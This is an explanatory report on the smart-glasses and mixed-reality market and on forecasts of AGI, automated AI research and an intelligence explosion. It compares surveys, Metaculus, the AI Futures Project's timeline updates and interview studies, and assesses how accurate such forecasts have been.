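Smart glasses are selling much faster than before. IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026 appear in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) and IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026). The table's growth rates for the two kinds of glasses are calculated from those figures.

| Device | Shipments, second quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
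|---|---|---|
| Glasses with audio or a camera but no display | 2.49 million | up by roughly 55 per cent |
| Glasses with a display | 505,000 | up by roughly 75 per cent |
| VR and mixed reality headsets | 548,000 | down 23.3 per cent |
| All | 3.55 million | up 35.3 per cent |

The glasses in the first row can't show digital objects, so they are not mixed reality in the sense used here. They let the wearer carry an AI assistant. Another research firm, Counterpoint, counts only "AI glasses". *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports that 96 per cent of them had no display.

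The growth rates also need careful reading. Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026) reports that shipments of display-less glasses rose 258 per cent in a year but only 22 per cent from the previous half-year. That is still strong, because the earlier half-year included Christmas. But growth slows in IDC's figures too. Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) gives growth of 167 per cent for the first quarter, about three times the rate in the table. In China, shipments of smart eyewear fell for the first time in the second quarter. IT之家's *2026 年第三季度中国智能眼镜市场均价 1542 元* (2026) reports that smart glasses sales there grew again in the third quarter, but that the research firm RUNTO cut its forecast for the year from 2.58 million to between 2.05 and 2.15 million.

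Analysts disagree about shipments of devices with displays. IDC found that they rose 86 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 5.1 per cent in the second, but Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) reports a 38.7 per cent fall for the same half-year, to 1.9 million. Differences in what the firms count and how they estimate sales could explain some of the gap, but it is too large to be confident about the total. Both firms find that display glasses are gaining and that headsets were losing ground by the middle of the year. Omdia's figures for share of shipments imply that headset shipments roughly halved.

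Omdia's forecast for 2026 already looks doubtful. In June, Omdia's *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth From 2027* (2026) predicted 6.2 million shipments for the year, down 12 per cent from 2025. Shipments were 1.9 million in the first half, so meeting the forecast would take about 4.3 million in the second, more than the roughly 3.9 million that Omdia's figures imply for the second half of 2025. Omdia also expects the standalone headset market to grow again in 2028, but only if Apple introduces a cheaper Vision Pro around then.

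It is unclear whether Apple will do so. It launched the Vision Pro in 2024 at $3,500 and may have shipped around 600,000 that year. In spring 2026, unnamed sources claimed that Apple had stopped developing it after an updated model failed to raise sales, according to Sims (2026), in *Apple is giving up on the Vision Pro after weak sales*. Users complained about its weight, and it reportedly had a far higher return rate than any other Apple product. Apple kept selling the existing model, according to UNIAN's *Apple визнала провал гарнітури Vision Pro за 3500 доларів*. In August, MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees* (2026) relayed a report that Apple had cut jobs in the group behind it. A month later, Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s next Vision Pro reportedly on ‘life support’ amid design debate*, reported that executives were still weighing several designs,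 so Apple may not have abandoned the project.

Meta has spent far more. *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (Sims, 2026) reports that Reality Labs lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026. Losses reached about $92 billion after the third quarter. Meta has stopped developing its main VR app, Horizon Worlds, beyond basic maintenance, and Zuckerberg says the company will now release new VR devices only when it has a major advance. The next device, a pair of VR glasses weighing about 100 grams, is due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99.

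### Thirty years of early dates

People who work with mixed reality devices have repeatedly expected everyone else to adopt them soon. Kurzweil made a similar forecast in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg, 1993: VR and AR will be everywhere | 2000 to 2003 | He says he was "off by a factor of three" |
| Kurzweil, 1999: people will routinely use 3D displays in glasses and contact lenses | 2019 | Display glasses were still a small market in 2026 |
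| Four in five AR and VR users, in Ericsson's 2017 trend report: these technologies will be as common as the Internet | Within three years | Ericsson conceded that they had not reached the mainstream that quickly |
| Half of smartphone users, according to Ericsson in 2019: everyone will wear light, fashionable AR glasses | 2025 | About half a million display glasses shipped in the second quarter of 2026 |
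| Zuckerberg: the metaverse, a shared virtual world, could be worth trillions of dollars | 2030 | Not yet due, but Meta has moved its investment elsewhere |

Kurzweil was right that companies would build displays into glasses, but wrong about how soon most people would want them. His method of extending trends in computing may predict the speed of a chip, but it is little help in predicting comfort, price, battery life or how people feel about a camera on someone's face. Reviewers and analysts still describe these problems.

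Current forecasts are ambitious too. In late 2025, EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, planned to sell 10 million pairs of AI glasses a year from 2026, according to Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* (2025). By IDC's figures, all companies combined shipped about 4.7 million smart glasses without displays in the first half of 2026. Zuckerberg hopes eventually to reach "many hundreds of millions or billions of people". ChatGPT has already reached that many people, partly because they already owned devices that could run it.

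## When do forecasters expect it, and how good have such forecasts been?

Hardly any survey questions mention a singularity by name. Forecasters usually estimate when AGI, the automation of AI research or superintelligence will arrive instead, and their central estimates range from 2027 to the end of the century. Some early writers expected thinking machines too soon, while expert panels have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests.

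### Different events, different dates

AGI could arrive without setting off an intelligence explosion, and AI could take over AI research before it could do most other jobs, so forecasters who give a date for one of these events are not necessarily predicting when the others will happen.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The panel in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website that combines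 its users' forecasts. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's newest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

| Event | Definition | Who gave the date, and when | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence | Machines, networks or enhanced people surpass the human intellect | Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 |
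| Human-level machines | Machines match people | Kurzweil | 2029 |
| The Singularity | Change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | 2047, then 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | 2116, then 2098 |
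| AGI | An affordable commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| First general AI system | The website's own criteria | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

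Of these events, only Kurzweil's Singularity requires society to have changed. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives separate estimates for the technology and for its use. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and sees a 25 per cent chance of it by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. Adding those ten years to his 50 per cent date for AGI puts the change in working life at around 2044.

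### Would an explosion follow?

AI Impacts also asked researchers about Good's loop, using the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that this argument had an "even chance" (41 to 60 per cent) of being broadly correct.

That probability applies only once AI can do the research, so it isn't the chance of an explosion by a particular date. Someone who held both median views from 2023 would put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 50 per cent and the chance of an explosion by 2052 at about 25 per cent.

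Researchers' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that the pace of technology would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people in every profession, the figures were 10 and 60 per cent. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

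The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about a social transition when it had its panel rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale of past technologies. On average, experts assigned a 35 per cent probability to the level of electricity, 24 per cent to that of agriculture and 11 per cent to that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a one-in-three chance of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040.

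### How the dates have moved

In 2016, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061. It hardly changed until 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013, so expert forecasts haven't moved steadily in one direction.

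The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so a 50 per cent chance overall corresponds to 62.5 per cent on the conditional forecast. Interpolating between that forecast's median of 2050 and its 75 per cent point of 2065 gives a date of about 2057.

Superforecasters' estimates have changed more than those of these experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, while the experts gave 45.5 per cent. In 2026, superforecasters gave roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2047, after the same adjustment, though the 2022 and 2026 questions define AGI differently.

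The median forecast on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, and was October 2032 in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. The groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all saw the same few AI models come out.

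### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved fastest. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple method for estimating when an automated coder will arrive. It estimates how many times as fast AI makes engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the result would double every five months, and that an automated coder would arrive when the speedup reached 20 times. The result must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about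 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If AI now makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the same method gives May 2029. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, the method gives September 2027.

The group also tried extrapolating company revenue and METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

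Three months later, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast again because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They all now think one will probably arrive in 2027. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

This is a large revision to base on one uncertain measurement. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. The low end of what METR thought plausible was a total pace 1.3 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, it has made research about 1.2 times as fast, compared with 1.7 on METR's central figures.

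Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He considers the shift towards earlier dates broadly right, and thinks people should have treated it as important months ago, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. But he worries that some now overreact by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Leaders at those companies give slightly later dates. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60 per cent chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Both work for companies trying to build what they predict, so they know more than outsiders but also have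 more reason to sound confident.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to find out why researchers disagree, and reported the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They had invited 182. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students. Three others worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profit organisations.

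Field and colleagues described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the participants they interviewed clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having the ideas harder.

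Most company researchers saw a fairly clear route to automated research through step-by-step improvement. Academics and former company researchers were more divided, and several academics expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement and expected gradual change.

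The participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where raising the subject can make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, so we can't tell who is right from where a researcher works.

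Interviews like these can show what reasons researchers have, but not how common each view is. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share of about 60 to 90 per cent, and this sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues found seven participants through publications on the subject, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the idea seriously had more reason to agree to an interview. The interviewers did deliberately look for critics, and the sample included some.

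The counts also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. One author developed the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, helped classify participants' positions. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use, but in their results they count only half of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether such systems would stay internal.

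They didn't calculate a median date. One company researcher suggested a checkable forecast, that METR's time horizon would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings of about four months each. That points to spring 2027. The interviews ended just before October 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress sped up, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Forecasts of the threshold itself

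The oldest forecasts of superhuman machines have been the least accurate. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Von Foerster's date for infinite population passed in November 2026, though he never meant it literally.

Vinge's window runs from 2005 to 2030, so nobody can call his forecast wrong until then. Such a wide window was always more likely to prove right than a single date. If superhuman AI does arrive by 2030, Vinge will deserve credit for the date, but not necessarily for his reasoning, which relied mostly on faster hardware.

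Kurzweil's two dates are not yet due either. His date of 2029 for human-level machines was far from expert opinion in 2016, when AI researchers' median was 2061, but is now within a few years of the Metaculus median. This shift counts somewhat in his favour, though the forecasters who moved closer to him could also be wrong. His shorter-term forecasts are a better test, but one miss, on display glasses by 2019, isn't enough to measure his overall accuracy. To score him fairly, independent judges would have to assess every prediction as he worded it, including the vague ones, because a forecaster who picks the examples can get almost any score.

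Even a forecast with an exact date is hard to score unless people agree on a test in advance, and a forecaster can declare success without one. Musk, for example, had predicted that AI could be smarter than humans by 2026, and in November of that year he announced that superintelligence had arrived.

### Experts who expected too little

Forecasters can check predictions about AI's performance on tests much sooner, and experts have often been too cautious in these. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so one result doesn't prove the forecasts were bad.

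In late April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts on the institute's 2026 panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months, so the experts' forecast implied a sharp slowdown.

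Researchers haven't always revised their forecasts towards earlier dates, though. AI Impacts asked about the same 18 tasks in 2016 and in later surveys. Respondents in 2023 expected 15 of them later than the 2016 group had, even though they expected human-level AI in general sooner.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* made many detailed predictions, so people can check it before its main event is due. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. It thought the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the scenario, China had merged its AI projects and heavily prioritised computing power, and the leading American companies had secured themselves against major criminal hackers and disloyal employees. Neither development had happened.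 The largest numerical error was about public attention, which hadn't risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

The group that wrote the scenario also did this grading. They removed some older predictions from the new assessment, and they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping research at the beginning of the scenario. These changes may be reasonable, but independent graders might have made different ones. In November, the same group found that AI's contribution to the pace was ahead of the scenario. The two results concern different measures, but they show how much an assessment can change within three months.

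In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the benchmarks behind the scenario, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, but his result suggests that a scenario can predict test scores well and still be wrong about AI's progress on real work.

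### From a test score to a threshold

Forecasters who predict test scores well know how fast the scores are rising. To predict when an automated researcher will arrive, they must also know what score it would need, and no past case shows this. The AI Futures Project admits that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

Suppose the 50 per cent horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles exactly every four months. If AI can take over research once the horizon reaches a month of human work, about 167 hours, that happens in May 2027. If the threshold is a year of work, or 2,000 hours, it happens in August 2028. If the threshold is a hundred years of work, it happens in October 2030. A forecaster who knew the trend perfectly but not the threshold could therefore be wrong by more than three years.

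Forecasters also get little practice with such events. People who predict elections or test scores learn from their mistakes because new results keep arriving. Nobody has seen AI take over AI research, so nobody has learned how early or late their forecasts of it tend to be. Forecasters have underestimated test scores, but that suggests experts' dates are too late only if progress on tests carries over to the missing abilities, which Naam doubts.

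### How wording and selection move the medians

The two AI Impacts milestones in the table describe nearly the same achievement, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Yet in the 2024 survey the median forecast for occupations was 56 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues, who found a similar gap in earlier rounds, could not explain it. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

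A smaller change of wording also made a large difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers in which year the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 per cent, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. It asked others for the chance that such intelligence would arrive within fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Calculating these figures also involves choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

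Readers can also misunderstand what a percentage means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would choose each of three descriptions of AI as the best match for 2030. Its report presented the average answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out the criticism of this wording, which the institute later corrected. Someone who is certain that AI will fall between two descriptions could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose the more advanced one, without giving that description a 23 per cent chance.

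Survey forecasts also depend on who is asked. For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It found the researchers through academic publications, and the leading companies now publish less, so the survey probably includes too few of the people closest to the newest models. The respondents also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

A newer poll gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031.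 Five months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had said 2050, though they were asked about a system that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. Slightly more of the Cybernews respondents thought that recursive self-improvement already existed (26.2 per cent) than thought AGI did.
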